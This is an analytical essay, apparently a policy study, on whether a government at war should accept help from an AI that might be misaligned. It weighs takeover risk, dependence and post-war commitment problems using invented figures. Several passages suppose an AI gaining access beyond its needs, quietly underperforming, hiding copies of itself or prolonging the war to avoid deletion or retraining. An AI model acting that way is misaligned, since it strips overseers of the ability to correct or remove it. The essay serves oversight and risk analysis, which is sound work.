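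People who expect a future led by the Chinese Communist Party to be very bad point to its censorship and its persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans. Some think that if AI made the party's rule impossible to overthrow, protests and dissident speeches would no longer threaten it, so it might become less repressive and most people might live fairly well. However, secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed in that way. Another worry is that a comfortable one-party world would stop making moral progress, because nobody could argue openly for changing it.

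Sceptics reply that an American leader with the same permanent advantage might be no more willing to give it up. Some add that a party so determined to keep power would be quick to stop an AI from taking it. The party may well want to, but officials afraid to report bad news could hide the problem until it was too late.

Most of this debate is about a party that controls the entire future. A neighbour of China that expected to lose a war to it would learn more from how Beijing governs Xinjiang and Hong Kong today.

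### Whether winning would last

Talk of controlling the entire future assumes that the winner of an AI race would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. The winner might need a very large lead, which would be hard to keep. Competitors can copy a leading model by training their own on its answers. They can also steal it, because AI companies can't currently keep out the best-resourced state hackers. A state that feared permanent subjection might sabotage or bomb the winner's data centres. Even with a big lead in software, the winner might not be able to build enough drones and other weapons quickly.

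A sudden burst of AI progress could create the necessary lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make loss of control more likely. They don't consider any of these points conclusive. In a footnote, they suggest that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary gaining a decisive advantage, which supports the original asymmetry.

In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get what it wanted. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology and have driven off every visitor. This example is weaker, as he partly admits, because modern states have little to gain by subduing them.

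If these doubts are right, the rival would probably win a region rather than the world. Countries outside its control could then shelter exiles, arm resistance and eventually help free the territory it had taken, so the 2 percent yearly chance looks more realistic than the 0.2 percent. An AI would face some of the same obstacles, since it would need factories and its enemies would have AI systems of their own, so its 0.1 percent may be too low. But Mateusz notes that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation even if it couldn't give any country reliable dominance.

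### Losses that no later victory restores

Average durations don't account for the people a conqueror kills, who gain nothing when their country recovers. Poland survived as a country after less than six years of German occupation, but in that time Germany murdered about three million Polish Jews, roughly nine in ten.

The adviser should therefore count killings separately from the yearly harm of living under the rival. Suppose each year of foreign rule counts as 1 and the rival's massacres count as 200. The rival's victory then counts as 250 rather than 50. If the AI ruled for 1,000 years without killing anyone, its victory would be 4 times as bad as the rival's, rather than 20 times. If the AI killed everyone, the length of its rule would hardly matter, because nobody would be left to recover.

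The average also doesn't show who bears the loss. If the rival plans to exterminate a minority, the chance that its regime might fall in fifty years gives that minority no reason to prefer it. Whether a government may risk everyone's future to save that minority is partly a moral question about emergencies, which no ratio can settle.

### What to find out about the rival

The adviser should look most closely at whether the rival plans mass killings. Evidence could include how it has treated people it already rules, what orders it has given its troops, and whether it is drawing up lists of names. A massacre would change the comparison even if the regime responsible soon fell.

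The next factor is whether the rival can rule without human cooperation. If its police and army still depend on thousands of people who could refuse an order, 2 percent is a reasonable guess for the yearly chance of undoing the defeat. If machines could soon replace those people and reliably obey the leadership, that chance might fall to 0.2 percent, which would cut the ratio from 20 to 2. It also matters which countries would remain undefeated and whether they would help. The leader's age matters less than it appears to in the table, because successors usually keep what a conqueror has won.

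An adviser who expects the rival's AI to obey its masters for five centuries must also assume that engineers can make an AI reliably obedient. If the rival's engineers can do it, the government's engineers may be able to as well, and the government's own AI is less likely to be misaligned than officials feared. If nobody can do it, the rival probably can't entrench itself this way, but it may lose control of its machines after it wins.

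## Calculating whether the help is worth its risk

The contest between the government and its rival can end with the country free, ruled by the rival, or ruled by an AI. The outcome depends on who rules in the end, so if the rival conquers the country and then loses control of its own AI systems, that counts as rule by an AI. The adviser needs to know how probable each outcome is if the government accepts the help and if it refuses, and needs some measure of how bad each outcome would be.

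Staying free counts as a loss of 0, the rival's rule as a loss of 1, and AI rule as a loss of *k*, so *k* is how many times as bad AI rule would be as the rival's. The earlier comparison of whether a country could undo each defeat gave values of *k* from 0.5 to 20, depending mainly on how long and how cruelly the AI and the rival would each rule.

Suppose the rival ends up ruling with probability *r* if the government refuses and *r′* if it accepts, and an AI ends up ruling with probability *a* or *a′*. Refusing has an expected loss of *r* + *ka*, and accepting has an expected loss of *r′* + *ka′*. Accepting is better only if its expected loss is smaller, which rearranges to

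*r* − *r′* > *k* × (*a′* − *a*)

The government should accept the help only if the fall in the probability of the rival's rule, multiplied by the loss from that rule, exceeds the added takeover risk multiplied by the loss from AI rule. The highest takeover probability it should tolerate is therefore *a* + (*r* − *r′*)/*k*.

### The running example in numbers

Suppose that if the government refuses the help, the rival has a 40 percent chance of ending up in charge and an AI has a 2 percent chance. Accepting cuts the rival's chance to 15 percent. If AI rule is 5 times as bad as the rival's, that 25-point drop offsets a 5-point increase in the risk of AI takeover. Accepting is therefore worthwhile only if the total risk of AI takeover stays below 7 percent.

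An official who puts the chance of misalignment at 20 percent, as in the earlier example about test records, must also estimate how often a misaligned AI would turn its new access into lasting control. If it would do so half the time, the probability of takeover is 10 percent. Accepting help then has an expected loss of 0.65, against 0.50 for refusing, so the government should refuse. If it would do so a fifth of the time, the probability of takeover is 4 percent and the expected loss from accepting is 0.35, so the government should accept.

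The official's opinion of the AI's intentions is the same in both cases. The answer changes because a misaligned system could do more with the access in one case than in the other, and engineers can study that without knowing the system's intentions. At 20 percent misalignment, accepting is worth the risk as long as fewer than 35 percent of misaligned systems would succeed in taking over, which sets the limit on takeover probability at 7 percent. Strong enough evidence about intentions can also change the answer. The clean test record in the earlier example lowered the probability of misalignment only to 18 percent, which leaves the takeover probability at about 9 percent if half of misaligned systems would succeed. Reporting the password lowered the probability of misalignment to 7 percent, which brings the takeover probability down to 3.5 percent, well under the limit.

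If the AI had a 10 percent chance of taking over, accepting its help would raise the country's chance of staying free from 58 to 75 percent, but the government should still refuse. Even if they agreed on every figure, a general who wants the best chance of victory could recommend accepting the help while an official who wants the smallest expected loss recommends refusing it.

| How many times worse AI rule is | Highest acceptable takeover probability if refusing carries 2% | The same if refusing carries 8% |
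|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 20 | 3.25% | 9.25% |

Refusing might carry an 8 percent risk because the rival could enlist an AI that it distrusts just as much. At a ratio of 5, the limit then rises to 13 percent, so an offer with a 10 percent takeover probability becomes worth accepting.

That argument is easy to misuse, because the 10 percent has to cover takeover by any AI, including the rival's. Suppose the whole 8 percent risk comes from the rival's AI, and the government's own AI separately carries a 10 percent risk. If enlisting the government's AI did nothing about the rival's, the combined risk would be about 17 percent, and the government should refuse. If enlisting it halved the danger from the rival's AI, the total would be 13.6 percent, still just over the limit. A general who cites the rival's AI as a reason to accept has to explain how accepting would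 make that AI less dangerous.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does a similar calculation for two states that must each either race to build a superintelligence or pause. It values a safe win at 1 and allows the harm from uncontrolled AI, *C*, to be greater than 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, so *k* here equals *C* + 1. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure the technology is possible, the paper's formulas favor pausing once AI rule is about 2.6 times as bad as defeat, provided the other state pauses too. If the other state keeps racing, AI rule has to be about 9.9 times as bad for pausing to be better, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose and is still exposed to its rival's carelessness.

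The paper is a preprint that has not undergone peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its most questionable number is the 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

### Survey estimates of an AI catastrophe

In the most cited of these surveys, from 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according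 to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

AI Impacts, the group behind that survey, ran it again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey team thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Some of those researchers are more worried. In one of the interviews that SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind,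 compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and safety researchers were overrepresented.

The gap between the median and the mean matters for the rule because in 2023 the median was below the running example's 7 percent limit and the mean was more than twice the limit. A government that gave every researcher's answer equal weight would have to use the mean, since expected loss rises in proportion to probability. Critics doubt both figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the distant future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

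Results also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent before the event began, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes partly to who chose to come. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and other experts in November 2026, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from Yann LeCun's under 0.01 percent to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent.

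Definitions of catastrophe differ just as much. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A takeover that killed nobody wouldn't count. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower bar, under which a financial loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years.

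The government needs to know the chance that this particular AI takes over if it gets this particular access, and none of these numbers measures that. Most of them also include disasters that people cause with AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 37.9 percent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years.

The surveys are more useful for checking the estimated risk of refusing, since AI could go wrong in many ways whatever the government decides. An official who puts that risk at 2 percent is much more optimistic than the median researcher in the 2024 survey. That may be reasonable, because the researchers considered a broader danger over an unlimited period, but the official should be able to explain the difference.

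A government that asked its own AI to estimate the risk and checked the answer against five other models would probably get similar answers and learn very little. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models' answers varied far less than the human researchers' had. Kauk thinks this is probably because the models repeat what people have written, including published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

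### When officials can't agree on the probability

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade wasn't an unreasonable estimate. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A government still has to decide, and it can start by calculating the result at both ends of the disputed range. If its officials' estimates of the takeover probability range from 3 to 6 percent and the ratio is 5, they don't need to settle the disagreement, because they should accept the help at either figure.

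If one official says 4 percent and another says 10, the dispute does matter, because the limit is 7 percent. A minister who found both equally credible would average their estimates and get exactly that. The other inputs are uncertain too. If the AI's help cuts the rival's chance by only 10 points instead of 25, the limit falls to 4 percent, so exaggerating what the AI can do for the war effort is as dangerous as being complacent about its motives.

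Many people would refuse to average because they dislike relying on a probability that nobody really knows. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this dislike in "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" (1961) with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. When people can bet on red or on black for the same prize, most choose red. When they can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if fewer than 30 balls are black, and the second only if more than 30 are. People make both choices because they prefer the bet whose odds they know.

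Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. Some consider it a mistake, since no single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Others think it is a reasonable response to poor evidence. In the running example it usually favours refusing, because the 40 percent estimate for the rival is based on missile counts and past wars, while the 10 percent estimate for the AI is based on very little evidence.

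Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made this attitude a precise rule in "Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior" (1989). The decision-maker keeps every plausible probability estimate, calculates each option's expected loss under the estimate least favourable to it, and picks the option with the smallest such loss. If the government puts the chance of a takeover at 4 to 10 percent if it accepts the help and at a firm 2 percent if it refuses, the worst expected loss is 0.65 for accepting and 0.50 for refusing, so it refuses.

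Guarding against the worst estimate can also favour accepting. If the risk under refusal could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, the worst expected loss from refusing is 0.80, which is higher than the worst expected loss from accepting. Officials who apply worst-case reasoning only to the AI's offer bias the comparison towards refusing.

The usual objection to such rules is that they can forbid every option, as Cass Sunstein argued against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A government that banned any step that might plausibly end in an AI takeover couldn't accept the help, but it couldn't refuse it either, because the rival's AI might take over instead. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids this problem by comparing the worst cases with each other, but the result still depends on the most extreme estimate that officials include. If they apply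 Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent to accepting but not to refusing, they will refuse even when defeat is certain. If they apply it to both, the two options look almost equally hopeless and the rule gives hardly any guidance.

One remedy is to be strict about which estimates count as plausible. Anyone who offers an extreme figure, high or low, should have to describe how this AI would get from its new access to lasting control, or what would stop it. Another is the economist Leonid Hurwicz's 1951 proposal to give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. With estimates of 4 and 10 percent for accepting and a firm 2 percent for refusing, the government would refuse if it gave the higher estimate more than half the weight. The cabinet would still have to decide how cautious to be, but it would have to express that decision as a number and defend it.

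### Errors to look for in the general's memo

The general might write in the memo that the rival's victory is certain, probably in a sentence like "if we refuse, we lose", with no probability attached. Replacing the 40 percent with certainty makes the AI's help appear to cut the rival's chance by 85 points. The limit at a ratio of 5 then rises from 7 to about 19 percent, and almost any offer would pass. The adviser could ask whether the general has also drawn up plans for a government in exile, as someone who really thought defeat was certain presumably would.

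A subtler error is to treat an uncertain risk as a small one. The memo quantifies the rival's threat but only describes the AI's threat as "speculative" or "theoretical", then leaves it out of the calculation. An official who thinks the probability of an AI takeover is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent should use the average, 10 percent, rather than the lower figure.

Opponents of the AI tend to make the reverse mistake and leave out the risk under refusal or enter it as zero. At a ratio of 5, omitting a true risk of 2 percent lowers the limit from 7 to 5 percent. Omitting a true risk of 8 percent lowers it from 13 to 5 percent, and the government would then turn down help with a takeover probability of, say, 9 percent that it ought to accept.

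The most common error is probably to compare only two options, accepting the help or refusing it and carrying on as before. The government could also negotiate, delay, find human allies, or use a weaker system that it has better reason to trust. The figures below are invented, like the others, and keep the ratio of 5.

| Option | Probability that the rival rules | Probability that an AI rules | Expected loss |
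|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and fight on alone | 40% | 2% | 0.50 |
| Accept, if half of misaligned systems would take over | 15% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Accept, if a fifth would | 15% | 4% | 0.35 |
| Bring in a human ally | 30% | 2% | 0.40 |
| Use a weaker system | 25% | 3% | 0.40 |
| Ally and weaker system together | 19% | 3% | 0.34 |

The ally and the weaker system would each help less against the rival than the AI would, but using both is still slightly better than accepting the AI's help on the more favourable assumption, and far better on the less favourable one. Officials who compared only accepting the AI's help with fighting on alone would have missed this. The weaker system might be an older model that the government has tested for years, or one that can only find flaws in the government's own networks. It loses its advantage if officials keep giving it more access to make up for its weakness.

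Negotiation needs an extra entry in the calculation, because even a settlement that holds usually means giving something up. Suppose the rival would settle for a border province whose loss counts as 0.1, but would break the agreement and conquer the whole country 20 percent of the time. With the takeover risk still at 2 percent, the expected loss is about 0.38, which is better than fighting on alone. The two sides could also negotiate about the use of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. An agreement between two enemies to keep AI out of a particular war would be a smaller undertaking, though each would still need a way to check that the other was complying.

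Delay isn't in the table because its value depends on how good the tests are, as in the earlier example of waiting a year. It works well with the other options. For example, an ally that holds the front for six months gives the engineers that time to find out what a misaligned system could do with the access.

Careful analysts also leave out third options, often to keep a model simple. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model can only race or pause, and they expect that continuing development with more attention to safety would be the rational choice under some very specific circumstances. Leaving out such options does less harm in a model than in a cabinet's decision. A general who has shown that accepting the AI's help is better than fighting on alone still has to show that it is better than the best combination of the alternatives.

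## What power the AI gains by being useful

The calculation so far assumes that the takeover risk is fixed when the government accepts the help. But a helper that does good work usually gets more tasks, more passwords, more machines and more people who rely on it. An AI that couldn't have taken control in the first month of the war might be able to by the twentieth. The adviser therefore has to estimate how much power the AI would gain by helping, as well as how much the help would benefit the government.

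### The dispute over relative gains

Political scientists argued about this kind of comparison in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A state's *absolute gain* is what it gets from an agreement, and its *relative gain* is what it gets compared with its partner. Kenneth Waltz had written that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?", because a partner that takes two thirds of the profit may use that share to damage or destroy them.

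Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this idea to argue against scholars who thought international institutions could persuade states to cooperate. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear falling behind others, even if not all of them want to get ahead. He thought even friendly countries had this fear. Studies he cites suggest that a European plan for monetary union broke down in the 1970s partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy believed West Germany was gaining too much.

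Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. (This *k* has nothing to do with the earlier ratio between AI rule and the rival's rule.)

Suppose that, on some common scale of power, the AI's help is worth 4 to the government and helping is worth 7 to the AI. The deal is then worth 4 − 3*k*, so the government should accept only if *k* is below 4/3. For example, the deal is worth 1 if *k* is 1, and −2 if *k* is 2.

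Grieco expected *k* to be higher when the partner is an old adversary, when the issue is security rather than trade, when the state's power is declining, and when the partner can easily turn its gains into influence elsewhere. The AI isn't an old adversary, but the government is losing a contest over its security, and the AI can use a password to one network to get into others, so the government's *k* should probably be high.

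Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that Grieco's formula is more permissive than his claim that states turn down deals from which their partners gain more. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the result is 0.5. Lieshout reads any result above zero as a reason to accept, though Grieco hadn't specified a threshold.

Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignored what happens to a state that refuses. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more and still sign if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy. If the government would lose 3 by refusing, it should accept whenever 4 − 3*k* is greater than −3, which raises the limit on *k* from about 1.3 to 2.3.

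### Adding the rival, and asking what a lead can do

Grieco's formula has only two parties. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains hinder cooperation between two states but found that they matter much less when more states are involved. A state that falls behind one partner may be pulling ahead of its other competitors.

The government therefore has to count its gain on the rival along with the AI's gain on the government. Suppose that repairing the government's networks shuts out the rival's spies and leaves the rival 2 worse off. The government gains 6 on the rival but falls 3 behind the AI. If *m* is the government's sensitivity to the gap with the rival, the deal is worth 4 − 3*k* + 6*m*. With *k* at 2 and *m* at 0.5, the deal is worth 1, so the government should accept it, whereas it would be worth −2 if the government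 ignored the gap with the rival.

This should reassure the government only a little, because Snidal thought relative gains could still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate, and here there are only three parties. If the rival surrendered, *m* would fall to zero and the same arrangement would be worth −2.

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) argues that a state's concern for relative gains comes from the constraints it faces and should not be treated as part of its preferences. In Powell's model, a partner's lead matters when the partner could profitably use it in a war, and matters much less when the losses from war would be too great. A political scientist's blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), warns that the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which both sides of the debate liked to use,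 does not fit cases where one player can eliminate the other, because players in that game cooperate on the expectation that they will meet again.

If Powell is right, the government should choose *k* by asking engineers what the AI could do with each thing it gains, not by how nervous its ministers feel. An archive of old satellite photographs would give the AI a lead it could hardly use against anyone, but an administrator's password might let it lock people out of their own machines. Even some of Grieco's opponents, such as Charles Lipson, expected states to watch relative gains closely where security was at stake.

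A partner that gains too much can sometimes pay the others to stay. Grieco mentions the special subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System. An AI has no money or territory of its own, so it could offer only more help, which would make the government depend on it even more.

### Five things the AI could gain

Much of what the AI could use against the government is also what it needs to do its job, so it could become more powerful without stealing anything.

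| What the AI gains | How the work provides it | What taking it back would require |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Repairing networks needs standing passwords | Changing the passwords and finding any accounts the AI created |
| Computing power | Faster analysis needs more chips | Turning off machines that other services also use |
| Knowledge of the government | The AI reads plans, messages and staff files | Retiring the system, if it hasn't copied the files elsewhere |
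| People who rely on it | The AI does work that staff used to do | Months or years of hiring and training |
| A precedent | One success makes the next permission easier to get | Refusing something that officials allowed last time |

Precedent is the easiest of these to overlook. Officials who watch the AI repair 500 security flaws without an accident will wonder why it still has to ask before each repair. Each extension of its authority can look too small to argue about. In the running example, accepting the help was worthwhile as long as it added no more than 5 percentage points to the takeover risk. Ten extensions that each added half a point would use up that margin, and the cabinet might never have discussed any of them.

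An aligned AI would gain all five things for the same reasons, so the gains alone are no evidence of misalignment. How the AI uses access it doesn't need is better evidence. But the power is a risk even if the AI is harmless today, because a spy who gained control of it, or a faulty update, could make it use the same passwords against the government.

### Power from being hard to replace

In "Power-Dependence Relations" (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. That dependence rises with how much the other party wants what the first can provide, and falls with how easily it could get it elsewhere. An AI that offered a country at war its only chance of survival would therefore have enormous power over that country.

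The AI also depends on the government for electricity and computers. At first this gives the government more power than the AI. Power shifts toward the AI if it finds other computers to run on while the government loses the people who used to do the work the AI now does.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman showed how a state can build up this sort of power through ordinary trade. He described how Nazi Germany bought a growing share of south-eastern Europe's exports in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of Germany's. Ending the trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany, so Germany had influence there even when it made no threats. Hirschman also noted that exporters in the smaller country acquire an interest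 in keeping the larger one happy. Officials who had built their careers on the AI's successes could become a similar lobby for the AI.

Germany could stop buying. An AI that openly refused to work would give itself away, though it might quietly do worse work and blame the data. The greater danger is that even a rational government could become unwilling to switch it off.

In the less favourable version of the running example, accepting had an expected loss of 0.65 and refusing 0.50. Suppose the government accepted anyway, and that a year later its own specialists have left. Without the AI, the rival's chance of winning would now be 60 percent, up from 40. Even if removing the AI brought the takeover risk back to 2 percent, removal would have an expected loss of 0.70. Keeping the AI still has an expected loss of 0.65, so the government should now keep it, even though it should have refused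 the help originally.

Depending on the AI is more dangerous than depending on electricity or satellite navigation, as armies already do. Those systems have no aims, so dependence on them gives power only to the people who can control or disrupt them. The government has an unresolved suspicion about the AI's aims, and the longer it depends on the AI, the more it would lose by acting on that suspicion.

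### What happened at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department has adopted AI very quickly. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal for commercial AI models, with Google's Gemini, and it added ChatGPT and Grok within nine months. According to Vincent, the portal was intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. That figure doesn't show how many people use the portal or would struggle without it. The department's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified paperwork in areas such as logistics and administration, and its suggested uses include filling out travel forms. Losing it would inconvenience staff without seriously harming military operations.

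Maven, the intelligence platform where Claude and other models helped identify targets, is much closer to the running example. It had lost an important supplier before. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract to help analyse drone footage for Maven, and other contractors carried on the work. But Maven was only about a year old then, and far fewer people relied on it.

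The department found it harder to part with Claude. It had planned to add the model to GenAI.mil before its dispute with Anthropic over safeguards. In that dispute, the department demanded to be free to use any AI it bought for whatever its leaders considered "lawful purposes". It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to purge the company's products from all national security systems. Anthropic sued, and Vincent reports that in late August 2026 a federal district judge ruled the department's actions "illegal and baseless".

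It isn't clear why the department missed its six-month deadline for removing Claude. Getting a replacement through security checks and making it work with the existing software takes time. Some officials may also have wanted to keep a tool they liked, or hoped the court would make the change unnecessary.

The dispute was about a company's terms rather than an AI's aims, so any power that came from being hard to replace went to Anthropic. The episode provides some evidence against the bleakest view of dependence, because the department ordered the removal of a model its own analysts were using. But the department had other suppliers and could take several months, while the government in the example might not have other suppliers or that much time.

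An unnamed official told Vincent that the department was building a system to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier. Having several models on one portal is a sensible way to do that, and it follows from Emerson's theory. It protects less against misalignment if the other models have the same hidden flaw, and it doesn't help a unit that can't do its work without AI.

### Signs that the government is losing its alternatives

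In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe how an organisation can lose the ability to check its machines. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer people who could later notice the machines' mistakes. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior staff speed this up by turning what they know into training data for their replacements. The cost of automating a task also falls much faster than the cost of checking the result, so organisations are tempted to use work that nobody has checked.

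The model is theoretical and covers a whole economy, so it can't show how fast this would happen in an army. As a rough illustration, an agency with 200 image analysts that stopped hiring and lost 10 percent of them each year would have 118 left after five years and 70 after ten. Few would leave during a short war, but those who stayed might get badly out of practice.

Officials can test whether the government is becoming dependent on the AI by switching it off for one day a month, without warning, and measuring how much work still gets done. If analysts cleared 60 percent of the day's images without the AI in January but only 25 percent in June, the government is losing its ability to manage without it. Officials should also keep dated estimates of how long it would take to remove the AI completely. If the estimate grows from two weeks to four months, the AI has become much harder to remove,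 even if nobody has given it new permissions.

Another sign is that reviewers approve nearly everything the AI recommends. They may have stopped reading carefully, or the AI may have improved. Planting errors in its reports would help show which. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors in spring and only 9 of 20 in autumn, they are no longer much of a check on the AI.

Officials should also check the permission records for temporary passwords that nobody cancelled, requests for access that the task doesn't require, and approvals whose only stated reason is an earlier approval. One excessive request is weak evidence of misalignment, since an overeager aligned AI might also ask for too much, but someone should be able to explain why the AI needed the access.

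Commanders may eventually ask to cancel the monthly test of working without the AI because they can't spare it for a day. Officials should treat that request as a failed test and start rebuilding the human team, since removing the AI permanently would be far harder than going a day without it.

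## What happens to the partnership once the rival is beaten

Officials who depend on the AI every day of the war may plan to remove it after they win. While the rival is attacking with the bigger army, an adviser can reasonably consider it a greater threat than the AI. But once the rival surrenders, the AI is the strongest power left besides the government, and its war work has made it stronger. If states ally against the most threatening power, as Walt argued, the government and the AI should now worry mainly about each other, as the United States and Britain came to worry about the Soviet Union after 1945.

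The government could ask the AI to promise in advance that it will give everything back. The AI would probably agree at once, because it needs the government's permission now and may not need it later.

### Why a wartime promise may not hold

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions, rational enemies have a possible settlement that both would prefer to a risky and costly fight. He argued that two things can stop them from reaching it. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. The other is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one party will later have both the power and the motive to break it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence, considers the commitment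 problem the greater danger.

Allies can have a commitment problem too. Suppose the government and the AI must divide 100 units of control over the country, and each would lose 10 units by fighting the other. Before enlisting the AI, the government would win such a fight 70 percent of the time, so fighting is worth 60 units to it. After a year of war against the rival, the AI has gained so much access that it would win 70 percent of the time. Fighting is now worth 60 units to the AI, so it has no reason to accept less, and the government can keep at most 40. The AI would gain by breaking an earlier promise to leave the government 80. The government would have done better to restrain the AI at the start, unless the AI's help against the rival was worth more than the 20 or more units the government lost.

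Powell returned to this problem in 2006 and attributed it to large, rapid shifts in power. Some promises can still hold after such a shift, because the weaker partner may still be able to make a fight too damaging for the stronger one. If the AI would lose 50 units by fighting instead of 10, fighting would be worth only 20 to it, and it would gain nothing by breaking its promise to leave the government 80. Fighting might be that damaging to an AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips.

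The government can't make a reliable promise either. During the war, officials might assure the AI that they won't delete or retrain it afterwards, but once they have won, they will have good reasons to do either. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would know this. If it expected to be the weaker partner after the victory, it would have a motive to hide copies of itself during the war or to prolong the war.

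### A model with three powers

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006; final version 2008) model what happens among three or more powers when nobody can make binding promises. Each player has a fixed amount of power. Any group that holds more than half of the remaining power can remove everyone else, and the survivors can then do the same to each other. All the players think ahead, and each wants above all to survive, and after that to have as large a share of power as possible.

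If the government has power 3, the AI 4 and the rival 5, the government and the AI can remove the rival with their combined 7. But the AI is then stronger than the government and removes it. A government that foresees this should leave the rival standing. The rival can't find a partner because it is stronger than each of the others and would remove whichever one had helped it. All three survive because the weaker member of any partnership can't trust the stronger one.

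Swapping the first two numbers gives the government 4 and the AI 3. Together they can still beat the rival, but this time the government would remove the AI afterwards, so the AI should refuse to help.

A government that can choose how much power to give the AI might therefore look for a safe amount. If the government has 3 and the rival has 5, the AI needs more than 2 for the partners to win the war, but must have less than 3 to remain the weaker partner. This safe range shrinks as the rival gets stronger and the government needs more help, and it disappears once the rival is at least twice as strong as the government. Against a rival with 7, for example, the AI would need more than 4, which would make it stronger than the government.

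In the model, the AI's offer is also evidence of its motives. An AI that valued its survival and expected to end up weaker wouldn't offer to help. One that does offer may expect to end up stronger, or it may trust some guarantee that the government will leave it alone. It may also want something other than its own survival, such as the government's victory. Officials fear the first explanation and hope for the last, but they can't tell from the offer alone which is right, partly because a system trained to be helpful will suggest a plan to almost anyone who asks. Officials could learn more by asking the AI how to dismantle it after the war and having engineers test whether the method works.

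### When the rival is already attacking

The advice not to eliminate the rival assumes that the rival won't eliminate the government. That holds in the model because the rival has only 5 of the 12 units of power and can't remove anyone alone. But in the running example, the government is losing to a rival that needs no partner to win, at least as long as the AI stays out.

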